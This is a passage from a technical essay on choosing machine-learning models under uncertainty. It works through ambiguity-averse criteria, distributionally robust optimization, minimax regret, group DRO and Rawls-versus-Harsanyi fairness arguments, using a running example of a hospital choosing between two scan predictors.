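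| β | F's score | Worst-case probability that the share is 0.4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.50 | 0.25 | F |
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.71 | F |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.95 | G |
| Near zero | 3.00 | 1 | G |

The choice switches at β = 1/log 3, or about 0.91. As β approaches 0, the agent's preferences approach maxmin expected utility over the candidates that have positive probability under Q and mixtures of those candidates.

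By contrast, a KL penalty on the data distribution, with a reference share of 0.1 and λ = 1, gives F a score of 3.76, because the worst case can raise the rare share to 0.94, far above anything the staff believe. That penalty would still apply if the hospital knew that the share was exactly 0.1, whereas the smooth criterion would then give F a score of 1.5 at every β, because there would be only one candidate.

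### Learning with a Dirichlet process

To use the smooth model on data, a learner needs a belief over all the distributions that the data might have. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, use a Dirichlet process, a standard way of putting probabilities on whole distributions. The user supplies a guess $p_0$ at the data distribution and a number α, which is roughly how many observations the guess is worth. After n observations with empirical distribution $\hat q$, the average distribution under the updated belief is

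$$\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\,\hat q + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\,p_0.$$

With only two kinds of scan, the process reduces to a beta distribution over the rare share. If α = 2 and $p_0$ makes the two kinds equally likely, the hospital starts with a uniform belief. With β at 0.25, F scores 2.07 after 20 scans, two of them rare, and the hospital chooses G. After 200 scans, 20 of them rare, F scores 1.54 and the hospital chooses F. A neutral hospital with the same beliefs would choose F both times. The extra data make the hospital less cautious even though β stays the same, whereas a KL penalty with a fixed λ gives F the same score in both samples.

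In the neutral case, the learner minimizes expected loss under the average distribution above. For linear regression with squared error, this can turn out to be ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Let $p_0$ make the response y and all the inputs independent standard normal variables. Then $y - \theta^\top x$ has mean zero and variance $1 + \|\theta\|^2$, so the objective is

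$$\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \theta^\top x_i)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}\left(1 + \|\theta\|^2\right).$$

Multiplying by (α + n)/n and dropping the constant leaves the average squared error plus $(\alpha/n)\|\theta\|^2$. Under the guess $p_0$, the inputs don't help predict the response, so any nonzero coefficient only adds noise. Someone who uses ridge regression may therefore be a Bayesian with no aversion to ambiguity. Bariletto and Ho use a similar argument to get the LASSO, which penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients. But their $p_0$ has to change with θ, so it is hard to interpret as a belief about the data.

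When φ is convex, no such simple formula exists. The learner draws a few hundred distributions from the updated belief, computes the expected loss under each, applies φ to each loss, and averages the results. In training, the gradient of each expected loss is multiplied by φ′ at that loss, so distributions on which the model does badly get more weight.

Bariletto and Ho tested the method on 200 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations and 90 inputs, of which only five affected the response. It predicted new data better on average than both ordinary least squares and ridge regression, and its performance varied much less between datasets. But ambiguity aversion probably doesn't explain much of the gain over ridge. Bariletto and Ho multiplied the squared error by 0.001 and set β = 1, which is equivalent to β = 1000 for the original loss. A model that always predicts zero has an expected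 loss of about 11 in this problem, and φ′ is only about 1% higher at that loss than at zero. They also started gradient descent from zero coefficients and stopped after 14 passes, which can keep coefficients small by itself.

Bariletto and colleagues report three tests on real data, in which they trained each method on many small batches. The table gives the average test loss, with its standard deviation across batches in brackets, in units of 0.0001.

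| Data | Batch size | No regularization | LASSO-type penalty | Robust Dirichlet method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 142 (127) | 7 (0.62) | 6 (0.40) |
| Wine quality | 30 | 14 (4) | 9 (0.80) | 9 (0.60) |
| Liver disorders | 20 | 12 (5) | 9 (1) | 7 (0.67) |

The robust method gave the most stable results in all three tests. But none of them includes the neutral Dirichlet criterion, so they can't separate the effect of φ from that of the prior guess.

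For data from several sources, Bariletto and colleagues use a hierarchical version that learns the shared guess from all of them. They trained it to predict diabetes, using data from 50 patients in each of two age groups. In the younger group, its average test loss was 0.00079, compared with 0.00106 for ERM on the pooled data and 0.00527 for ERM on that group alone. Here too, the comparison methods lacked both the prior guess and the convex φ.

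### Other uses of a posterior

Bayesian DRO, which Alexander Shapiro, Enlu Zhou and Yifan Lin proposed in 2023, puts the caution in a different place. It starts from a posterior over a parametric family of distributions, draws a ball around each member, and averages the worst cases:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\left[\max_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{R}_p(\theta)\right].$$

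Averaging is neutral toward ambiguity about which member is right, and the balls guard against the possibility that none is. With ε = 0.02, the ball around a share of 0.4 reaches 0.499, while the ball around 0 contains only 0. F scores 1.62, so the hospital keeps it. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows, but the balls stay the same size unless the user shrinks ε.

Dellaporta and colleagues instead build a single ambiguity set from the posterior. One of their sets is a KL ball around the average distribution. Another contains every p whose KL divergence from the candidates, averaged under the posterior, is at most ε. Oddly, this second set gets smaller as the hospital becomes less certain about the share, because spreading out the candidates raises the average divergence of every p. With ε = 0.02, if the hospital is certain that the share is 0.1, the set includes shares up to 0.165, and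 F's worst case is 1.82. If the hospital considers 0.05 and 0.15 equally likely, the set includes shares only up to 0.118, and F's worst case falls to 1.59. Van Oosten and Wang point out in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* that neither set shrinks to a single distribution when the posterior does, because Dellaporta and colleagues designed them for misspecified models.

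In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy for acting over many steps, "soft-robust" objectives lie between the average and the worst case. Esther Derman and colleagues (2018) put probabilities on the models in an uncertainty set and maximized the average return, which is neutral toward ambiguity. Elita Lobo, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Marek Petrik (2020) combined the average return with its CVaR across models. If the hospital uses this objective with weight w on the worst quarter of its belief, F's score is 1.5(1 − w) + 3w, and the hospital prefers G once w exceeds 1/3. The CVaR here applies to the expected losses of whole distributions, so a hospital that knew the distribution would score F at its mean loss for every w.

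### When averaging rewards doubt

Some learners use CVaR even when they know the distribution, as banks must. Van Oosten and Wang show that an obvious extension to several candidates, averaging the CVaR under each one, can reward uncertainty.

Suppose the hospital judges a predictor by its CVaR, the average loss over the worst quarter of cases. If the hospital knows that the share is 0.1, F's CVaR is 3. If the share is instead 0 with probability 0.75 and 0.4 with probability 0.25, F's CVaR is 1 in the first case and 6 in the second, where rare scans fill the whole worst quarter, so the average is 2.25. The hospital would therefore prefer F to a predictor that loses 2.5 on every scan when it doesn't know the share, but not when it knows the share is 0.1.

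This happens because CVaR is the minimum, over a threshold μ, of an expression that is linear in the distribution. Averaging the candidates' CVaRs lets each candidate have its own μ, while the CVaR of the average distribution uses one μ for all of them, so the average of the CVaRs is never higher. Van Oosten and Wang warn that a bank could lower its capital requirement under such a rule by adopting a widely dispersed belief. They also prove that applying a curve like φ before averaging doesn't solve the problem in general. The resulting evaluation matches one under some single distribution, for every belief and every act, only if the agent judges known risks by expected utility.

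To fix this, they first turn the belief into an ambiguity set and then take the worst CVaR over that set. They call the rule that produces the set an ambiguity iron. The set must have only one member if the decision maker is certain of the distribution. It must also have only one member, the average distribution, if the decision maker is neutral to ambiguity. The set must grow when the decision maker is more averse to ambiguity or the belief is more dispersed.

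One such rule caps the probabilities in the belief, just as CVaR caps the probabilities of the states. For an attitude b between 0 and 1, no probability in the belief may rise by more than a factor of 1/(1 − b). The set contains the average distribution under each belief within that limit. At b = 0, the set contains only the share 0.1, and F's CVaR is 3. At b = 0.5, the probability of the referral center can double to 0.5, so the set contains shares from 0 to 0.2, and F's worst CVaR is 5.

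A 50% credible interval would run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the same belief. Both percentiles are 0, so the interval would exclude the referral center's share and would stay the same if that share were 0.9. The upper end of Van Oosten and Wang's interval is the average of the upper half of the belief, so it rises when the unlikely share is larger. Their interval isn't designed to contain the true share with any particular probability, and in this example it excludes 0.4. However, the two intervals coincide for a uniform belief between 0 and 1, and they stayed close when Van Oosten and Wang updated that belief on simulated data.

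### Epstein's urns

Klibanoff and colleagues derived the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts and over bets on which distribution is true. They assumed that agents maximize expected utility when making the second kind of bet. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, attacks this assumption with a variation on Ellsberg's three-color urn.

An urn holds one red ball and two others, which are blue or green. A draw from a second urn, which holds one ball labeled r and two labeled b or g in unknown numbers, determines their colors. If r is drawn, one is blue and one is green. If b is drawn, both are blue, and if g is drawn, both are green. People who show Ellsberg's pattern for the colors prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but a bet on blue or green to a bet on red or green. For the same reason, they should prefer a bet on r to a bet on b, but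 a bet on b or g to a bet on r or g. Yet the smooth model rules out this pattern for the labels. If anything, the labels are more ambiguous than the colors. Blue has at least a 1/9 chance, because r comes up a third of the time and one ball in three is then blue, whereas b may have no chance.

Epstein also denies that φ represents a stable attitude. Suppose the label urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labeled r, and the agent then learns that at least 20 are labeled b and at least 20 are labeled g. A bet on blue should become more attractive. But the agent has no reason to favor b over g before or after the news, so its probabilities stay at one third for each label. Only a change in φ can explain the new preference. If Epstein is right, economists have no justification for using a φ measured in urn experiments in models of financial markets, and a hospital has none for carrying one value of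 β from task to task.

Finally, suppose someone announces that the agent's probabilities for the labels are correct. The agent now faces only known odds, but the formula still penalizes a bet on blue. The formula treats a two-stage lottery differently from a single-stage lottery with the same overall odds, which Epstein considers a mistake.

In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply that Epstein's states leave out information that the agent has. They use six labeled balls, two of them r, and treat each of the label urn's five possible compositions, from four b's to none, as a separate candidate. The chance of drawing b then ranges from 2/3 to 0 and that of drawing blue from 5/9 to 1/9, while r and red each have a chance of 1/3 under every composition. An ambiguity-averse agent with a symmetric belief shows Ellsberg's pattern for both urns, and more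 strongly for the labels. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two extreme compositions, which makes blue more attractive without any change in φ. Once the agent knows the exact composition, only one candidate is left, so ambiguity aversion has no effect.

This answers the three complaints, but it makes the model's predictions depend on how someone describes the states. Epstein had anticipated this move. He objected that if the label urn exists only in the agent's mind, a modeler can always add it to the states, and no observation could then refute the assumption about bets on distributions. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that physical urns make the assumption testable, and that the states should include whatever relevant information the agent has. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) derives the smooth criterion from preferences over ordinary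 acts, which avoids the need for bets on distributions.

The two sides also disagree about hedging. Suppose an agent can split its bet between two urns whose contents are determined independently. A maxmin agent gains nothing by splitting, because both urns may be unfavorable, but a smooth agent gains because that is unlikely. Epstein finds it more natural for someone who dislikes ambiguity to see no gain in splitting, while Klibanoff and colleagues find it more natural for them to value it. The latter cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which ambiguity-averse people did tend to value the split.

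The difference matters for a model that many sites will use. Suppose two sites have independent shares, each with the probabilities above, and the hospital scores the average loss over both. At β = 0.5, F's score falls from 2.33 to 1.95, and the smooth hospital switches from G to F. With k independent sites, the score is the same as for one site at kβ, so the smooth hospital becomes less cautious as sites are added. The maxmin hospital scores F at 3 regardless of the number of sites.

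### Why treat uncertainty about the share differently?

One possible justification is that probabilities of distributions usually have weaker support than probabilities within them. Bariletto and Ho object to plain averaging because it treats a partly subjective belief like a known distribution. This is a good reason to be wary of a Dirichlet posterior whose α someone chose for convenience, but it doesn't apply when the belief rests on solid evidence. Suppose a hospital network assigns the model at random, with equal probability, to one of four sites, three with no rare scans and one with a share of 0.4. The numbers are the same as before, but the odds are now known. On the view Klibanoff and colleagues defend, this is a single distribution with a rare share of 0.1, and F scores 1.5 at every β.

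Another justification is that over ten thousand scans, bad luck on single scans mostly averages out but an unfavorable share doesn't. If harm grows faster than in proportion to the average loss, a hospital that maximizes expected utility will minimize the average of φ over the candidates, where φ is the harm. This is the smooth criterion, but the hospital uses it because it dislikes bad long-run results, not because it dislikes unknown odds. It should therefore apply φ to the lottery over sites as well. At β = 0.5 it scores F at 2.33 and installs G, although it has no doubt about any probability. Epstein's objection about mishandling a two-stage lottery doesn't apply to this hospital, because the draw of a site affects all ten thousand scans and the draw of a scan affects only one.

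## Should a robust learner minimize worst-case loss or worst-case regret?

When the share of rare scans could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3, DRO installs G because F's expected loss could reach 2.5. But if the share turns out to be 0.05, the hospital has accepted an expected loss of 2 when F would have given it 1.25. Worst-case loss ignores such missed opportunities, while regret measures them. A model's regret under a distribution is its expected loss minus that of the best available model under the same distribution. The rule is to choose the model whose largest regret is smallest:

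$$\min_\theta \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\left\{\mathcal{R}_p(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\mathcal{R}_p(\theta')\right\}.$$

Savage proposed minimizing worst-case regret in 1951 in response to the conservatism of Wald's worst-case criterion, as Kurtz and van Parys recount in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026). F's regret is highest at a share of 0.3, where it is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. G's is highest at a share of 0.05, where it is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. A hospital that minimizes worst-case regret therefore installs F.

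With two predictors and an interval of shares, the regret rule picks whichever predictor is better at the midpoint, because the difference between their expected losses is linear in the share p. Here the midpoint is 0.175, below the 0.2 at which F and G tie, so the rule picks F. If the hospital considers every share from 0 up to some limit, the regret rule switches to G only when the limit passes 0.4, whereas DRO switches at 0.2.

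### Noise that no model can remove

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) recommends minimizing worst-case regret because DRO is sensitive to noise. In the paper's example, a learner estimates a mean under squared error and can choose only 0.3 or 0.6. Under a noiseless distribution, every observation is 0.1. Under a noisy one, observations are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even predicting the true mean of 0.5 would give an expected loss of 0.25.

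| Estimate | Loss, quiet distribution | Loss, noisy distribution | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6 over 0.3, which lowers the loss by 0.03 under the noisy distribution but raises it by 0.21 under the quiet one. Without the unavoidable loss of 0.25, the losses under the noisy distribution would be 0.04 for 0.3 and 0.01 for 0.6, and DRO would pick 0.3. Regret is the same either way, because subtracting the best model's loss removes any loss that all the models share.

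Unavoidable losses can also change the hospital's choice under DRO. Suppose every common scan leads to a follow-up visit that adds 4 to the loss, whichever predictor reads the scan. The worst-case expected loss becomes 5.3 for F and 5.8 for G, so DRO switches from G to F, even though every regret stays the same.

Whether this sensitivity is a defect depends on what the loss measures. If the hospital has to pay for the follow-up visits, the loss should include them, and F now works as a hedge because it does best on the scans that cost most. But the 0.25 in Agarwal and Zhang's example may only reflect randomness in the data, which need not harm anyone. Squared error and log loss both include such a term. A learner who chose one of them for convenience has a good reason to prefer regret, especially if some groups have noisier labels than others.

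Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which DRO looks better. Their version has a small positive number ε, set here to 0.01.

| Model | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

DRO picks f₃, which they consider arguably the right choice. Compared with f₂, f₃ does 0.01 worse under the first distribution and 0.5 better under the second. The regret rule picks f₂, because f₁'s perfect score under the first distribution makes f₂ and f₃ look almost equally bad there.

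### Learning and computing regret

Agarwal and Zhang's learner has n examples from one distribution and a finite set of alternative distributions, each of which multiplies the probability of any example by at most B. For bounded losses that change smoothly with the prediction, they prove that with high probability the trained model's regret under every alternative exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case regret by at most roughly B/√n, times a factor that depends on the size of the model class and the number of alternatives.

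DRO has a similar guarantee for loss. The difference matters when one model is best under every distribution. The regret guarantee then keeps the trained model close to the best one under all of them. With only the DRO guarantee, the trained model's loss under a low-noise distribution can be as high as the best achievable loss under the noisiest one.

With squared error and a convex model class, the error in the regret guarantee shrinks like B/n if some model has almost no regret under any of the distributions considered. Agarwal and Zhang construct a problem that meets these conditions, but where DRO's worst-case loss approaches its optimum no faster than about 1/√n. Noise affects two models' losses similarly, so the difference between the losses varies less from sample to sample than either loss does.

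Regret is harder to compute, because the learner needs the lowest achievable loss under every distribution. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a weighted ERM problem in every round and may need on the order of n² rounds. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), who call regret "excess risk", avoid these repeated problems by training one extra model for each distribution alongside the main one. The extra models' current losses are biased estimates of the lowest achievable losses, but the bias shrinks as these models improve. With convex losses and m distributions, the error after t rounds is roughly √(log m / t), which is close to the best possible rate.

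Both methods rely on a finite list of distributions. Kurtz and van Parys note that outside a few simple cases, minimizing worst-case regret is intractable even when the original problem is a linear program. For decisions made in stages, *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) uses worst-case welfare instead of regret, partly because each treatment plan's regret depends on the values of the other plans, so the problem can't be solved one stage at a time.

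### Regret about good luck

Kurtz and van Parys object that the regret rule can be less cautious than ignoring uncertainty. Suppose the training share were 0.22 and the hospital's range still ran from 0.05 to 0.3. The hospital would install G under either ERM or DRO, but F under the regret rule, even though F has a higher expected loss at the training share (2.1 compared with 2) and a higher worst-case loss. The regret rule favors F because the hospital would miss out on F's lower loss if it installed G and the share turned out to be unusually low.

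In one example, the problem is where to locate a hub when the cost of serving a customer is the squared distance. The regret-minimizing location had a higher cost than the ordinary one under the predicted distribution of customers, and a higher worst-case cost at every radius.

They propose comparing each model with the best robust model for the same radius γ, instead of the best model for each distribution:

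$$A(\theta, \gamma) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_\gamma}\mathcal{R}_p(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_\gamma}\mathcal{R}_p(\theta').$$

They call this gap adversarial regret. Their method, globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO), looks for the model that keeps the gap small at every radius. It is meant for predictions whose accuracy nobody can usefully bound in advance. Suppose the hospital's reference share is 0.1 and it considers radii up to 0.2. At radius 0, G is 0.5 worse than F, and at radius 0.2, F's worst case is 0.5 worse than G's, so their largest absolute gaps are equal. As a fraction of the best achievable worst case, F's largest gap is 25% and G's is 33%, so the relative version of GARO selects F. The hospital doesn't have to commit to one radius, but it still has to choose the largest radius and how much the gap may grow with the radius.

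### How an unchosen option changes the choice

Suppose a new predictor, M, loses 2.3 on common scans and nothing on rare ones. The hospital's range is again 0.05 to 0.3.

| Predictor | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret without M | Worst-case regret with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| G | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| M | 2.185 | – | 0.935 |

With M available, the regret rule chooses G instead of F, although nobody installs M. At a share of 0.3, M's expected loss is only 1.61, which increases F's regret. DRO chooses G with or without M.

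For a fixed model class, the regret rule has the same form as variational preferences. The penalty subtracted for each distribution is the loss of the best available model on that distribution, up to a constant and some smoothing that changes no score. A high penalty therefore means that every model in the class has a high loss on the distribution, not that the agent doubts it. M lowers the best available loss at a share of 0.3, which reduces the penalty there relative to a share of 0.05 from 0.75 to 0.36. The higher share then counts for more, and F no longer ranks first.

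John Milnor studied the axioms behind both rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951). *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives a modern version. Both rules respect dominance, favor hedging and treat all candidate distributions alike, but they differ on two conditions.

| Change to the problem | Ranking by worst-case loss | Ranking by worst-case regret |
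|---|---|---|
| Add an option | Never changes | Can change if the new option is the unique best under some distribution |
| Mix every option with the same act | Can change unless the act is constant | Never changes |

The first condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second is the independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler restricted to constant acts. DRO violates the full axiom in the case of the follow-up visits, because their cost differs between common and rare scans. Stoye (2011) put the standard criteria of statistical decision theory into a single axiomatic framework, where independence also separates regret from worst-case loss.

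A Bayesian satisfies both conditions, because subtracting the best achievable loss lowers every model's average score by the same amount. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any other rule based on regrets violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The regret rule therefore can't come from the single preference order over all acts that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem requires, so its axioms have to describe choices from menus instead. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye identifies perceived ambiguity with failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas Ghirardato and colleagues identify it with failures of the independence axiom.

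### When an engineer chooses the menu

Herman Chernoff objected to the regret rule in 1954 on the grounds that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff never showed that the rule leads to worse results. A decision maker, such as Manski's farmer choosing which crop to plant, wants to do well with the options they actually have, and consistency across hypothetical sets of options doesn't help with that.

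This reply is weaker for a learner, because an engineer decides which model class to train, whereas the land and climate largely determine the farmer's options. Removing M from the class cuts F's worst-case regret from 0.89 to 0.5 without changing F's predictions, and if F were the only model, its regret would be zero. Low worst-case regret may therefore mean only that every model in the class fails in the same places. An engineer can also steer the choice by adding a model. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that any option with the lowest cost in some scenario becomes the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs.

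Even when the hospital randomizes, a predictor it never uses can change how it divides scans between F and G. With only F and G available, the regret rule assigns F to 60% of scans and G to 40%, which lowers the worst-case regret to 0.3. If a predictor that loses 2.7 on common scans and nothing on rare ones becomes available, the shares change to 51% for F and 49% for G.

With a fixed benchmark, adding models to the class would leave the ranking of the others unchanged. The hospital could subtract the loss of the predictor it already uses, or an estimate of the lowest loss that any predictor, in the class or not, could achieve. The rule would then be an ordinary variational preference, and the unavoidable noise would still cancel because the benchmark includes it.

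### The debate over treatment choice

Economists have argued about regret mostly when discussing how to choose treatments and policies. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), Manski criticizes the use of hypothesis tests to choose treatments. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly keeping the old one, however much each error would harm patients. Manski recommends judging a trial by maximum regret, which multiplies the probability of an error by the size of the loss.

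The main complaint about maximizing worst-case welfare is that the resulting decision may not depend on the data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a policy maker who might not be able to tell whether a new policy is better even with an infinite sample, and proves that the worst-case rule keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

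The hospital would have the same problem if it had to decide in advance how to respond to every possible sample, with the share anywhere from 0 to 1. Always installing G guarantees an expected loss of 2. Any rule that sometimes installs F has a higher expected loss at some share above 0.2, so minimizing worst-case loss means installing G even after a million common scans. Installing F when the observed share is well below 0.2 keeps regret low at every true share, because mistakes are likely only when the true share is near 0.2, where they add little loss. The complaint doesn't apply to DRO when the hospital first uses the data to narrow the range and then takes the worst case over the narrower range.

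Minimizing worst-case regret also has drawbacks in these problems. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough unresolved, infinitely many rules achieve the minimum. All of them randomize for at least some data, and two of them can recommend quite different policies from the same data. The researchers therefore select the rule that randomizes least. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) shows that the regret criterion can also be uninformative under some sampling designs if the goal is a good quantile of outcomes, such as the median, instead of a good average.

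In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) offer a new argument for minimizing worst-case regret. Their decision maker gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs among the possibilities, then multiplies welfare or regret by that weight. Two of their requirements are that states with zero weight have no influence, and that if the chosen option would be optimal in some state, giving that state more weight doesn't change the choice. Weighted regret always meets these requirements, but weighted worst-case welfare often doesn't.

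The argument is weaker against DRO. A small weight shrinks positive welfare toward zero, so an unlikely state can look like the worst one. But if losses are never negative, a small weight makes a state look better, and the highest weighted loss meets both requirements.

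## Is minimizing the worst group's loss about uncertainty or about fairness?

So far the hospital has mostly kept the share of rare scans within some range. A common method in machine learning has no such range. It sorts the training data into groups and picks the model whose highest average loss in any group is lowest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P_g}[h(\theta, \xi)],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of the data in group g. If common and rare scans are the groups, F scores 6 and G scores 2, so the hospital installs G.

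Minimizing the worst group's loss is DRO over every possible mixture of the groups, because a model's expected loss in a mixture is a weighted average of its group losses and is highest when the worst group has all the weight. F's score of 6 is therefore its expected loss at a site where every scan shows a rare condition, but it is also its average loss on patients with rare conditions at a site where they are one in ten. A hospital that uses this objective because the mix might change is responding to ambiguity, while one that uses it out of concern for those patients is pursuing fairness, even if it knows every probability.

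### When the mix of groups may change

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the method, which it calls group DRO, against spurious correlations, patterns that hold in most of the training data but not everywhere. The paper's Waterbirds dataset shows birds against land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues treat each combination of bird type and background as a group and guard against every mixture of the groups. They avoid a broader set, such as a divergence ball, because its worst case may be a distribution that would never occur in practice.

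ERM classified 97.3% of the Waterbirds test images correctly, but only 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and few of the blond celebrities are men, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training image. A model with almost no loss on any training example has almost no loss under any mixture of the groups, so group DRO had almost no training loss left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The average accuracy of early-stopped group DRO was three or four points below that of fully trained ERM.

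Group DRO is still a strong baseline in 2026. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the following worst-group accuracies, in percent.

| Benchmark | ERM | Group DRO | Their reweighting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 58.6 | 69.0 | 71.0 |

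The reweighting method gives more weight to training images that resemble a reference set made up mainly of minority groups, then runs ordinary ERM, without optimizing for a worst case. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups get about 6 and 10 times the average weight. Someone who merely expected a population rich in those groups could train the same way, so high worst-group accuracy does not by itself show ambiguity aversion or concern for fairness.

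Group DRO is also sensitive to wrong labels, because mislabeled examples tend to have high losses. When Jo and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 52.2%, while their own method still reached 85.3%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes erratic results for group DRO and another method to validation data with only two examples per minority group.

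Jo and colleagues justify worst-group accuracy as a measure of robustness to changes in group proportions, including the extreme case of a population with only one group. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) instead justifies it as a way to make sure that performance on minority groups counts. That is a good reason when the groups consist of people, but not when they consist of waterbirds, which have no claim to accurate labels.

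### When the groups are people

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues start from speech recognizers that work well on average but make more errors on minority accents. They treat accuracy as a resource to distribute and present their work as an application of the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. Their algorithm has no information about which group each user belongs to or how many groups there are, except that every group makes up at least a share α of the users.

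That is enough for a bound. If a group with distribution $P_k$ makes up at least a share α of a population with distribution P, then $P_k$ gives no data point more than 1/α times its probability under P. The chi-squared divergence of $P_k$ from P is therefore limited:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{P_k}{P} - 1\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{P_k}\!\left[\frac{P_k}{P}\right] - 1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

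A ball of this radius around P contains every group, so the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as any group's loss. For α = 0.1 the radius is 9. Hashimoto and colleagues use the square of this number, 81, which gives a ball that still contains every group but is larger than necessary.

The ball also contains distributions that match no group. The worst-case distribution may concentrate on hard examples from across the population, and Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the minorities the method protects may differ from those known to suffer from social bias. They consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

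Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on autocomplete systems. Online workers retyped tweets in African-American or Standard American English using one of ten systems, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate what would happen over time if dissatisfied users left. Using DRO instead of ERM raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85, but the majority did slightly worse. Because the workers stood in for speakers of each dialect, the results are weak evidence of how the speakers themselves would react.

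Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, allow for attitudes less extreme than caring only about the worst group. They treat a model's group losses as the values of a random variable, with each group's share as its probability, and score the model with a law-invariant coherent risk measure. They also require aversity, meaning that unequal group losses must score higher than their mean. In this setting, subadditivity has a new justification, because without it someone could make a model look fairer just by dividing people into finer groups.

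Their main example is CVaR, which can range from the average loss over all patients to the loss of the worst-off group, depending on its level. The probabilities are just each group's share of the patients, so the hospital need not be uncertain about anything. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) extends this approach to other measures, including weighted averages of the mean and CVaR.

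Williamson and Menon identify the worst-group end of the CVaR scale with Rawls, and the equally weighted average of the groups with the economist John Harsanyi. But Harsanyi gave equal weight to every person, which gives a different average when the groups differ in size. If the hospital weights groups equally, F averages 3.5 and it chooses G, but if it weights patients equally, it chooses F, as in ERM.

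### Rawls and Harsanyi

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. To find principles of justice, he asked what people would agree on behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position or talents. The veil turns a question about how to treat different people into one about choice under uncertainty. In each state, the chooser turns out to be a different member of society, and each act is a possible arrangement of that society. In the hospital's case, the chooser is a patient who doesn't yet know whether their condition is common or rare.

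Harsanyi used the same device before Rawls, but with a different decision rule (*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, 1975). His chooser is equally likely to be any member of society and maximizes expected utility, which means maximizing the members' average utility. If loss measures harm and one patient in ten has a rare condition, this chooser picks F, while a chooser who considers only the worst position picks G.

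Harsanyi objects that the maximin rule is absurd in ordinary life. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. He finds the difference principle no better as a moral rule. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. The principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off.

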